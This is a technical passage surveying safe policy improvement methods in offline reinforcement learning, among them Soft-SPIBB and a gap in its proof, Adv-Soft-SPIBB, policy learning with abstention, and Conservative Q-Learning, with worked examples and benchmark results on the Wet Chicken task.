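With a threshold of 10, SPIBB leaves an action with nine records exactly as it was and lets the program do anything with an action that has ten. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, by Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, replaces this cut-off with a budget. In every state, the new policy π may differ from the incumbent π₀ only so far that

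Σₐ e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) | ≤ ε

Here ε is the budget and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. One version of it is

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| / δ ) )

Moving probability to or from a rare action uses much more of the budget than moving it between two well-recorded actions. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for rare actions and ε/2 for all others.

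In the earlier two-action example, with 950 records of A, 50 of B and δ = 0.05, the errors are 0.096 for A and 0.419 for B. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B therefore uses about 0.005 of the budget. A budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 19 points, so the new policy picks B about 24% of the time. SPIBB would leave B at 5% or raise it to 100%, depending on the threshold.

This method, Soft-SPIBB, has an exact version that uses linear programming and a much faster approximate one. The approximate version repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the largest improvement per unit of error, until the budget runs out. On random 50-state problems, Nadjahi and colleagues found that the worst 0.1% of its runs fell slightly below the incumbent only when the incumbent was very strong and the log had fewer than 20 episodes.

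### The hole in the safety proof

The published guarantee for Soft-SPIBB depends on an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. For every state and action, it requires that

average error at the next step ≤ κ × error at this step, for some κ < 1/γ

where the average is over the next states and the incumbent's actions in them. The proof needs this because the error in an action-value includes the errors one step later, two steps later and so on, discounted by γ each time. If each error is at most κ times the previous one, they add up to at most 1/(1 − κγ) times the first. If κγ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

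Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single action leads with equal probability to one of n end states. Suppose n = 2 and the log contains the action 100 times, so each end state has about 50 records. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records, so it is √2 (about 1.41) times as large in the end states as at the start. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1.05, but here it would have to be at least 1.41.

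In general, the error grows by a factor of at least √n, and by more if the records are split unevenly. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this factor, because both errors shrink at the same rate. Two end states break the assumption for any γ above 0.71, and a large enough n breaks it for any γ above zero.

The same thing can happen wherever an action leads to many states that the log rarely reaches in any other way. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used for their tests, which had a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no pairing of incumbent and log that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

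The counterexample invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB chooses bad policies, because the example has only one action and therefore only one possible policy. Even if the proof were correct, the guarantee would be of little practical use, because with γ = 0.95 and κ = 1 it permits a loss of about 15,600 × ε × V_max, and the experiments set ε to 2. Still, at least two later works, including Simão and colleagues' paper on estimated incumbents, repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

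### The repaired algorithm

The repaired version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a second condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the incumbent according to the returns in the log:

Σₐ Q̂(s, a) π(a | s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s, a) π₀(a | s)

Q̂(s, a) is the average discounted total reward that followed action a in state s. "Adv" stands for "advantageous", the name for a policy that meets this condition. Scholl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value in every state is at least

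V(incumbent) − ε G_max / (1 − γ)

where G_max is the largest possible discounted total reward in absolute value.

The proof starts from a standard identity, which writes the difference in value between two policies as a discounted sum over the states the new policy visits. Each visit contributes the gain from choosing one action with the new policy and all later ones with the incumbent. If the observed averages were exact, the second condition would ensure that no visit contributes a loss. Because they are not exact, each visit may contribute a loss, which the budget limits to εG_max. The discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ).

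In the two-action example, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each gives G_max = 1/2, so a budget of 0.1 allows a loss of at most 0.05. The user knows this figure before looking at the data, whereas SPIBB's permitted loss depends on the estimated gain. The error bound also lacks SPIBB's factor of 2^|S|, because the proof uses average returns instead of estimated transition probabilities.

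The theorem requires the returns for each state and action to be independent, but in a single long log, returns that start close together share most of their rewards. With γ = 0.95, the return from any step contains 0.6 times the return from ten steps later. Using only visits at least 90 steps apart would reduce the shared part to about 1%, but a log of a million steps would then supply at most about 11,000 returns for any one state and action.

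### The Wet Chicken task

The benchmark, Wet Chicken, simulates a boat on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a five-by-five grid. The reward at each step is the boat's distance from the starting edge, from 0 to 4, so the reward is highest right beside the waterfall. If the boat goes over, it restarts in the corner farthest away.

The boat can drift, hold its position by paddling back at half power, paddle back at full power, or move left or right. One side of the river has no current but strong turbulence, which moves the boat up to 3.5 squares in either direction. On the other side, the current carries the boat 2.4 squares per step towards the waterfall, and turbulence adds or subtracts up to 1.1. The results are rounded to whole squares.

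Scholl and colleagues wrote an incumbent policy that an engineer might produce without knowing the exact probabilities. It steers to the middle square and then paddles back at full power to stay near it. In 10% of steps, it picks one of the five actions at random so that the data also include the alternatives.

With γ = 0.95, this incumbent has a value of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a completely random policy and 43.1 for the best possible policy. The incumbent is too cautious. From the middle square, the boat could paddle at half power without any risk of going over the waterfall in the next step, and it would stay about one square closer to the waterfall on average. If it drifted from there instead, it would have a 22% chance of going over.

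### Results with settings tuned for performance

Scholl and colleagues divide the methods into two classes. The first class lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then optimises freely. It includes RaMDP (Petrik and colleagues' reward penalty) and R-MIN, which gives any action with too few records the worst possible value. The second class, which includes SPIBB and all versions of Soft-SPIBB, restricts which policies the program may choose.

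The most elaborate method in the first class is DUIPI, which Udluft had developed with two other researchers in 2010. (The name stands for "diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration".) It calculates a variance for each action-value alongside the value itself. The variance combines the uncertainty in the estimated rewards, in the transition probabilities and in the values of the next states. DUIPI then subtracts ξ standard deviations from the action-value:

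Q_adjusted(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ξ √Var(Q(s, a))

If the errors are normally distributed, ξ = 2.33 gives a 99% lower confidence bound. To save time, DUIPI ignores correlations between the errors of different state-action pairs. The original version sometimes chose actions with no records, so Scholl and colleagues prohibited such actions wherever there was an alternative, which improved the results considerably.

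Each method ran 10,000 times on Wet Chicken and on the random 50-state problems, using the settings that performed best. The penalising methods generally had better averages, especially with large logs, and RaMDP had the best average on Wet Chicken. The restricting methods generally had better 1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs. The main exception was DUIPI, which had the best 1%-CVaR on the random problems once the logs were large. On Wet Chicken, it estimated the variance poorly.

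This pattern probably occurs because a penalty doesn't limit how much the policy can change. If a few lucky records make a bad action look good even after the penalty, the program will always take that action. A restriction limits the damage, but it also prevents some improvements.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the heuristic mentioned earlier that beat all the other SPIBB algorithms. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, so the program can drop a rare action without using any of the budget, as in the relaxed variant of SPIBB. Adv-Soft-SPIBB, which repairs the proof, performed only slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB.

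The best-performing settings, however, made the guarantees worthless. Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Soft-SPIBB did best with δ = 1, which gives a confidence level of 0. SPIBB did best on Wet Chicken with a threshold of 7, at which its theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,300, while the best policy is worth only 43.1.

RaMDP was again harder to tune than SPIBB. Its best penalty constant was 0.05 on the random problems and 2 on Wet Chicken, a 40-fold difference due partly to Wet Chicken's larger rewards. SPIBB's best threshold changed only from 10 to 7.

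### Results with meaningful guarantees

In a second test on Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues chose the settings so that the guarantees would rule out some outcomes. They allowed a new policy to be worth up to 8 less than the incumbent, which acted at random 20% of the time and was worth 29.5. This is very lenient, because a policy worth 21.5 is barely better than the random policy, which is worth 20.7.

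To find SPIBB's threshold, they solved its theorem for N∧, leaving out the estimated gain:

N∧ = 32 V_max² · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² )

With V_max = 20 (after shifting the values to centre them on zero), ζ = 8, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is:

- 32 × 20² / (8² × 0.05²) = 80,000
- ln(2 × 25 × 5 × 2²⁵ / 0.05) = 25.85
- N∧ = 80,000 × 25.85, or about 2.07 million

The paper prints 1,832,114, which is exactly what the correct formula gives if δ is 0.95, so someone probably entered the confidence level instead of the accepted probability of failure. The paper's rearranged formula also has V_max where it should have V_max², but that doesn't explain the discrepancy, since leaving out the square would give about 103,000.

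SPIBB would therefore need about two million records of an action in a state before changing how often the policy takes it there. The incumbent takes each of its less likely actions in 4% of steps. Even if the boat never left one square, collecting two million records of such an action would take about 52 million steps, or a century at one decision per minute. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the test for this reason.

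Counting the estimated gain would lower the threshold, but not by enough. Even if the estimated gain were 13.6, the full difference between the incumbent and the best policy, the threshold would still be about 284,000. The user also can't know the gain in advance.

The next table shows the results for the other methods over 10,000 runs. Scholl and colleagues set Adv-Soft-SPIBB's budget to 0.01, which permits a loss of 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8. They tried it with the Hoeffding error bound given above and with one based on Maurer and Pontil's inequality, which is narrower when the returns vary little. All the guarantees were meant to hold in at least 99% of runs.

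| Steps in the log | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding: 1%-CVaR | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil: 1%-CVaR | Guaranteed value, both versions | DUIPI: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
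| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guarantees held in every run. They were far too pessimistic for Adv-Soft-SPIBB, because even its worst policies were slightly better than the incumbent at every log size. But its improvements were small. With a million steps, the worst 1% of policies achieved 19% of the possible improvement with Hoeffding's inequality and 43% with Maurer and Pontil's.

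A million steps give 8,000 records for each of the 125 state-action pairs if they are spread evenly. With that many records of each of two actions, a budget of 0.01 lets the program move only about 10 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Switching completely from the incumbent's preferred action to an alternative would take roughly 570,000 records of each.

Lowering the permitted loss, ζ, to 4 reduced the 1%-CVaR at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality, and from 35.4 to 33.2 with Maurer and Pontil's. Reducing the accepted probability of failure, δ, tenfold to 0.1% lowered it much less, to 31.9 and 34.9 respectively. The effects differ because the number of records needed grows with the square of 1/ζ but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. An organisation short of data should therefore relax ζ before δ.

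DUIPI was the only method whose guarantee reached the incumbent's value. With up to 50,000 steps of data, it returned the incumbent with its random actions removed. At 100,000 steps the guaranteed value equalled the incumbent's, and at 500,000 it was 7.7 higher, which would justify a switch even with ζ = 0.

But DUIPI's guarantee depends on approximations. It assumes that errors are normally distributed, ignores their correlations and treats their effects as linear. At 500,000 steps, the guaranteed value was only 0.5 below the 1%-CVaR, which left little margin for error. The approximations worked on this task, but nobody has proved that they work in general, and an organisation couldn't check them from its log.

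### Reducing the data requirement

Later researchers have tried to shrink the logarithm in SPIBB's formula, where the factor 2^|S| contributes most. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this factor by splitting each transition into a series of two-way choices. For example, if an action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first choice is between state 1 (0.5) and any other state (0.5). If the outcome is not state 1, the second choice is between state 2 (0.6) and state 3 (0.4). The overall probability of state 2 is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

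The intermediate points carry no reward and no discount, so every policy keeps its value. Nobody has to build this model, because it appears only in the proof and the SPIBB algorithm stays the same. The factor 2^|S| becomes 2², though the proof must now cover more states. The logarithm changes to

ln( 8 · |S|² · |A|² / δ )

For Wet Chicken this is 14.7 instead of 25.8, which lowers the threshold from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million. With only two outcomes per choice, Wienhöft and colleagues can also replace the general error bound with one calculated from the beta distribution, which lowers the threshold further to about 0.87 million. The saving is larger in larger problems. In their example with 100 states, the first change alone reduces the threshold from about 100 million to 21 million.

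This more than halves the data requirement for Wet Chicken, but no improvement to the logarithm could close the gap, because the multiplier of 80,000 would remain.

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are still infeasible, so in their experiments they chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the loss it permits, and found the lower thresholds that permit the same loss under the new bounds. On the 25-state grid, SPIBB with the lowest of these began to improve on the incumbent with about half as much data. Results on Wet Chicken were similar. The new bounds make SPIBB more data-efficient, but the loss permitted in such comparisons is too large for the guarantee to offer meaningful protection.

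Another approach is to get more out of each record. Engelen and colleagues pool the records of state-action pairs known to behave alike, and they also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the value that the best policy would achieve if every random event went as badly as possible. They then remove any action that would do worse than that even if every random event went as well as possible, because no optimal policy would take it. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

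They compared these methods with ordinary SPIBB at a threshold of 200, repeating each experiment 1,024 times. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by up to two orders of magnitude in a taxi task and a Pac-Man maze but had no effect on the other three tasks. A more thorough method of finding removable actions was impractical. One solver took six hours to show that a single action could not be removed, and another had not produced a result after twelve hours.

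A drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states. In some tasks, the worst runs fell further below the incumbent than with ordinary SPIBB, although a threshold of 1,000 suppressed this in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantees also remained weak. A player in rock-paper-scissors wins or loses one point per round, so two policies can differ by at most 40 points, yet the permitted loss was 41.4 at a threshold of 200 and 19.1 at 1,000.

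Engelen and colleagues didn't test Wet Chicken, but pooling could help there. In each lane of the river, the boat meets the same current and turbulence in all five squares, whether it drifts, moves left or moves right. To pool the 15 state-action pairs in each lane, an analyst would have to know this beforehand and estimate the boat's movement instead of its destination. With Wienhöft and colleagues' best threshold, each pair would then need about 58,000 records on average instead of 870,000.

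Galesloot and colleagues use a "shield" to remove dangerous actions before running SPIBB. The shield provides a different guarantee, which needs much less data. It divides the incumbent's probability for the removed actions equally among the remaining ones. In their version of Wet Chicken, where going over the waterfall also brings a large penalty, an action is acceptable if the boat can then reach the waterfall's edge with a probability above 80% without going over.

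With about 1,900 records of an action, the shield's range for each transition probability extends roughly 0.05 either side of the estimate. That may be precise enough to rule out dangerous actions, and SPIBB's value guarantee needs a few hundred times as many records. Adding the shield doesn't reduce the number of records SPIBB needs, and the value guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded incumbent.

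Shielding also improved DUIPI when logs were small. The gains were largest in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

The shield's guarantee probably contributed little to these gains. With 100 records, the ranges still extend about 0.2 either side of the estimate, which makes it hard to certify an 80% chance of success over several moves. In states where no action qualifies, the program keeps the action that comes closest and any others nearly as good. This rule seems sensible, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

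## Treatment rules that defer to the default when unsure

SPIBB's guarantees need so many records partly because errors accumulate over a long series of decisions. Many policies make only one decision per person, such as whether to treat them, and no later state depends on it. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study this simpler problem in *Policy Learning with Abstention*. Their method learns a policy that may abstain for some people, leaves those decisions to the incumbent policy, and tests the result on held-out records.

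### Abstaining where good policies disagree

There are two actions, treating and not treating. The analyst chooses a set of permitted policies, such as all age cutoffs or all small decision trees. The basic algorithm then has four steps:

1. Split the records in half. On the first half, find the permitted policy with the highest estimated value.
2. List the other permitted policies whose estimated values are nearly as high.
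3. Make an abstaining version of each one, which follows the top policy where the two agree and abstains where they disagree.
4. On the second half, pick the abstaining version with the highest score. An abstention scores the average of the two actions' outcomes plus a small bonus, p.

Suppose the top policy treats everyone over 50, and a cutoff of 58 does nearly as well. The abstaining version treats people over 58, doesn't treat people 50 or younger, and abstains for those in between. A policy that differs from the top one for only a few people must come closer to its value to count as nearly as good, because we can estimate the effect of a small change more precisely from the log.

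The algorithm never estimates how much the treatment helps each kind of person, a task that can be much harder than finding a good cutoff. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) instead estimates each patient's treatment effect directly and defers to the default when the uncertainty interval includes zero.

### How the bonus speeds up learning

Abstaining scores p more than choosing between the two actions by coin toss. The better action scores half the treatment effect more than the coin toss, so abstaining scores higher than the better action whenever the effect is smaller than 2p.

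Sawarni and colleagues measure learning by regret, the shortfall from the best permitted policy. Without a bonus, regret generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many records. With a bonus, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the same reduction takes about ten times as many.

To see why, suppose two near-optimal policies disagree about a fraction D of people. One treats these people and the other doesn't, so a coin toss for each of them gives the average of the two policies' values. Abstaining therefore scores this average plus pD. The average may fall short of the best policy's value because of estimation error, but this error is only about e√D, where e is the error for policies that disagree about everyone. Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

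e√D − pD ≤ e² / (4p)

whatever D is. If the policies disagree about many people, the bonus outweighs the error, and if they disagree about few, the error is small. Since e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, e² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With p = 0.05, quadrupling the log might reduce e from 0.05 to 0.025. The limit on regret then falls from 0.0125 to 0.0031, whereas without a bonus it would only halve.

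The full bound is proportional to

[d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / (p n κ²)

where d measures how flexible the set of permitted policies is (1 for cutoffs on a single score) and κ is the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy gave anyone either action. A small bonus or a small κ makes the bound much larger. If the unstated constants in the fast and slow bounds are both 1, then with p = 0.05 and a trial that treated half its participants, the fast bound becomes the smaller one only after about 20,000 records.

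A more basic limitation is that the fast rate treats the abstention bonus as a real gain. If abstaining is worth no more than a coin toss, the guarantee returns to 1/√n. In one set of simulations by Sawarni and colleagues, abstaining usually beat always choosing an action, but the score favoured abstaining by adding a bonus of 0.05 per abstention.

The bonus can correspond to a real gain. If the treatment changes everyone's expected outcome by at least h, the right action is worth at least h/2 more than a coin toss. The analyst can then set p = h/2 and use further records to learn what to do where the policy abstained. Under some extra conditions, the final policy's regret shrinks at the fast rate without any bonus. The bonus can also represent protection against changes in outcomes since the log. If outcomes may have shifted by up to some amount, always choosing one action risks losing that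 whole amount and a coin toss risks losing half of it, so maximising the worst-case value is the same as maximising the score with p equal to half that amount.

### Doubly robust estimates

The algorithm so far weights outcomes by known treatment probabilities. When the analyst has to estimate these instead, a doubly robust estimate limits the damage from errors by adding a model that predicts outcomes. For action a in situation s, a record with outcome r contributes

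ĝ(s, a) + [1 if the record's action was a, otherwise 0] / μ̂(a | s) × (r − ĝ(s, a))

Here ĝ is the predicted outcome and μ̂ is the estimated probability of the action. The formula uses a prediction for every record and corrects for prediction error using the records that contain the action.

Suppose treatment succeeds 60% of the time and 25% of the logged cases were treated. The table shows the average estimate of the success rate.

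| Outcome model | Correct probability (0.25) | Wrong probability (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (predicts 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong (predicts 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the model or the importance weight is right. Here both are wrong, and its error is 0.10, the product of the model's error (0.20) and the weight's relative error (0.5). It is still more accurate than importance weighting alone, which gives an estimate of 0.30, or the model alone, which gives 0.80.

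The errors in the two ingredients multiply, so each ingredient can be fairly inaccurate. In Sawarni and colleagues' theorem, regret keeps its fast rate if both errors shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, this allows errors of about 0.1 each, instead of 0.01. The analyst must fit each ingredient on records other than those it is applied to.

In a randomised trial the treatment probabilities are known, so doubly robust evaluation is unbiased even with a useless outcome model, and a good model reduces the noise. It therefore avoids the false gains in Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation, where the evaluation relied on the model alone.

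### Testing the policy with the incumbent as default

To adapt this to safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues run the algorithm on training records with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. They replace every abstention with the incumbent's action, then test the five candidates on held-out records. They start with the candidate from the smallest bonus, which usually changes the most decisions, and return the first one whose lower bound on the gain is above zero. Each test uses δ/5 (a Bonferroni correction), so the chance of approving a worse policy is still about δ. Only this test makes the method safe, because the incumbent's action may be worse than a coin toss for the people on whom the algorithm abstains.

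Deferring to the default can make a real gain easier to confirm. Suppose the incumbent treats nobody, and the log comes from a trial that treated half its participants at random. Treatment raises the success rate from 45% to 55% for half the people and leaves it at 50% for the rest. Treating everyone and treating only those who benefit both gain five percentage points. But the second policy agrees with the incumbent on everyone who doesn't benefit, so those people add no noise to its estimated gain. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound on the gain reaches zero at about 2,200 test records for treating everyone and about 1,100 for treating only those who benefit.

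Correcting for five candidates doubles the number of records needed, which cancels the saving from deferring here. If only a fifth of people benefited, deferring to the default for the rest would cut the number of records needed by a factor of five before the correction.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with the t-test and clipped-bound versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement, and with a safe welfare maximiser, which tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. They simulated people with five random characteristics, two of which determined the treatment effect. The logs had 200 to 5,000 records, and δ was 0.05. They varied the noise in one experiment and the gap between the incumbent and the best policy in another.

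- **Adopting something worse:** the abstention method did this in at most 5% of runs, over more than 2,000 repetitions. As the noise increased, its rate remained competitive with the other methods'.
- **Real improvement:** with 1,000 or more records, it found a better policy more often than any other method, whatever the gap.
- **Value gained:** at those log sizes, the policies it adopted also had the largest average gain.

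The welfare maximiser did better with 500 records or fewer, probably because the abstention method has to split its training records again and pass a stricter test.

These results are promising, but the task was easy. The average size of the treatment effect was 0.67, and the standard deviation of the noise was at most 1. Treatment effects in practice are often far smaller relative to the noise. The paper also gives the number of repetitions per setting as 100 in one place and 500 in another. With 100 repetitions, an improvement rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

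### Testing many cutoffs at once

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when candidates are similar, because their estimation errors tend to be correlated. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) uses this correlation for threshold rules, which treat everyone whose score is at least some cutoff. The score could be a predicted benefit, a risk estimate or age. A new cutoff changes decisions only for people whose scores lie between it and the incumbent's cutoff, so the method averages doubly robust estimates of the effect over only those people.

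Suppose the incumbent treats nobody, and two candidates treat the people with the top 20% and the top 25% of scores. Most people treated by the second candidate are also treated by the first, so the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.89. At an error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni correction for two candidates raises the margin from 1.645 standard errors to 1.96, but 1.80 is enough given the correlation. The program finds this number by drawing 10,000 sets of random errors with the estimated correlations and taking the 95th percentile of the largest error in each set.

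CSPI-MT uses 20% of the records to choose cutoffs and 80% to test them. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as all of them still look likely to pass. If several pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated gain on the whole log. A simpler version, CSPI, tests only one cutoff.

In two simulations with a permitted error rate of 5%, both versions approved a new cutoff more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement. They also approved one about 50% more often on data from a French trial, with age as the score, in which 33,797 unemployed people received either public or private job counselling. At the strictest error rate tested, the average improvement was at least four times as large.

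Much of this advantage probably comes from the outcome model. In the simulations, recorded characteristics explained about 93% of the variation in outcomes within each treatment group, and the model had the correct form. The French data are a more realistic test, although Cho and colleagues drew their logs from the trial's records and didn't deploy a new rule.

The finite-sample version of High Confidence Policy Improvement never approved a change, but this comparison was unfair because Cho and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which is much weaker than the clipped bound in the original method. With their settings, this version would need over 100,000 test records to approve even the best cutoff in the first simulation.

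They also checked the error rate in a case where the treatment hurt people on average and the incumbent policy treated nobody, so every change was a mistake. Picking the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. With both versions of the new method, the error rate stayed below the permitted level at every level tested, from 1% to 20%. The guarantee is only approximate for a finite log.

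Even correlated testing has trouble with thousands of candidates and small effects. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a trial of text messages at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for choosing and testing them. At a 10% error rate, a Bonferroni correction for that many candidates requires nearly ten times as many records as a single test. SNPL instead adds random noise when shortlisting policies, so that each record has little influence on which ones it picks. It can then test the shortlist on the same records with a smaller correction.

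The goal was to keep more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. With logs of 12,000 records resampled from the trial and bounds valid for any sample size, SNPL approved a new policy 99% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative. SNPL made no errors in any experiment. But with approximate bounds and 4,000 records, the plain Bonferroni correction gave larger gains than SNPL.

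The same experiments show that approximate tests can be unreliable on small samples. When logs had 500 records or fewer and only a quarter of the records were reserved for testing, up to 44% of the policies that passed one data-splitting method's test broke the limits.

### When the log can't support the comparison

All these methods need a log that covers both actions. Fixed rules, which are common in government, don't produce one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines a risk score that recommends whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, should require cash bail. The same facts always produce the same recommendation, so importance weighting can't evaluate a different recommendation for those facts.

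Researchers studying a risk score and bail recommendations for arrestees made assumptions about how outcomes could vary between cases, then chose the rule with the best worst-case result relative to the existing one. With 1,891 cases, 109 of which led to a new violent offence, they could justify classifying some arrestees as lower risk only if they gave fairly little weight to preventing such an offence. When they gave it a lot of weight, the method kept the existing score. It also kept the existing bail recommendations, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

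Hidden causes of treatment, as in the earlier clerk example, can make both models in a doubly robust estimate wrong, and abstaining where policies disagree doesn't help. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* widens each patient's interval to allow for hidden causes before deciding whether to defer. Jin and colleagues' sensitivity limit, Λ, serves a similar purpose.

Sawarni and colleagues' method also handles only two actions, so it can't choose a dose. They leave open how to run it efficiently for common kinds of policy such as decision trees.

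A rule can also improve the average outcome while harming many individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average treats the whole group. They propose limiting the probability that the rule treats someone who would have done better without treatment. If the limit is 5% and the two kinds of people can't be told apart, the rule could treat at most an eighth of the group.

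## Neural-network policies trained with pessimistic value estimates

Counting records, as SPIBB does, doesn't work when a state is a camera image or a list of sensor readings, because almost no state occurs twice. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke point out in *Deep SPI* (2025) that counting doesn't scale even when the number of states is finite. A customer described by 20 yes-or-no features can be in about a million possible states. With five actions, an analyst would need enough records of each of about five million state-action pairs.

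A neural network can predict an action-value for any state and action, even combinations missing from the log. Its predictions for those combinations are guesses, and a learner that picks the actions with the highest predictions will tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated. SPIBB-DQN addresses this by counting similar records in the log, which requires a good measure of similarity. Most other methods train the network to give low values to actions that the log doesn't support.

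### Conservative Q-Learning

The best-known of these methods is Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. In each round, the program looks for the action-values Q that minimise

α × [ average Q(s, a) over actions from μ − average Q(s, a) over logged actions ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

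All averages are over logged states. The target is the logged reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, so the last term fits the network to the data. The distribution μ represents the policy being trained. The first average lowers the values of actions this policy would take, and the second raises the values of actions in the log. The two cancel if the policy's action frequencies match those in the log. The user sets the strength of the penalty with α.

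With a finite number of states, the solution is

Q(s, a) = target − α × [ μ(a | s) / π̂(a | s) − 1 ]

where π̂(a | s) is the fraction of records in state s that contain action a. The fraction in brackets is the importance weight. In the two-action example, a candidate that always picks B has a weight of 20 on B and 0 on A. With α = 0.01, CQL lowers B's estimated value from 0.56 to 0.37 and raises A's from 0.50 to 0.51.

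The final policy balances the estimated gain against the penalty. It always picks B when α is at or below 0.0015, about 19% of the time when α = 0.01, and 6% of the time when α = 0.1. These figures would be the same for a log of a million records with the same proportions, because the penalty depends on how common an action is, not on the number of records. The user therefore has to account for the size of the log when choosing α.

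In practice, Kumar and colleagues choose the distribution μ that maximizes the penalty plus a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The first average then becomes the logarithm of Σₐ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the highest action-value. Implementing this takes about 20 extra lines of code.

With a large enough α, CQL underestimates the policy's average value. This is less pessimistic than underestimating the value of every action, and CQL may overestimate the values of actions that are common in the log. Kumar and colleagues checked whether CQL underestimates the average value on three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

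| Source of the log | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Successive policies during training | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Taking the lowest of 20 networks' predictions is a common safeguard against overestimation, but it failed badly here. CQL's estimates were always too low, though three logs from one robot are too few to tell how often that would hold elsewhere.

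Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL's policies with those from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate the logged actions, on 35 simulated robot tasks. The main version of CQL scored higher on 31 tasks, tied on one and scored lower on three. Two of the losses were small, but on a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, CQL scored 39 and cloning scored 57. A cloned policy is only a rough stand-in for the incumbent, and each score is an average over four training runs, which gives little information about the worst runs.

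### What CQL's safety theorem offers a decision-maker

Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy meets the safety condition with

ζ = 2 × [ C_r / (1 − γ) + γR_max C_T / (1 − γ)² ] × average of √( |A| (D(s) + 1) / N(s) ) − G

The terms are:

- **C_r and C_T** measure sampling error. With N records of an action in a state, the estimated reward is off by at most C_r/√N, and the estimated transition probabilities by at most C_T/√N in total. Both constants grow as δ shrinks.
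- **1 − γ** accounts for errors that build up over many steps. R_max is the largest reward in one step.
- **N(s)** is the number of records in state s. The average is over the states that the new policy would visit in the estimated model.
- **D(s) + 1** is the average squared importance weight, Σₐ π(a | s)² / π̂(a | s). It is 1 if the policy matches the log and 20 for a full switch to B.
- **G** is the estimated gain, as in SPIBB's theorem. It is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s).

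By the formula, a switch is riskier with fewer records, longer horizons and larger departures from the log. The formula is very loose even for a small problem. If a log of a million steps covers all 25 states of the Wet Chicken task evenly, and C_T comes from Petrik and colleagues' error bound, the first part of ζ is at least 120, while the best policy is worth only about 13 more than the incumbent.

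The formula gives 120 even for a policy that copies the log exactly and so has a true loss of zero. The proof bounds the errors in the two policies' values separately, so it has the same weakness as the separate test that Petrik and colleagues criticised.

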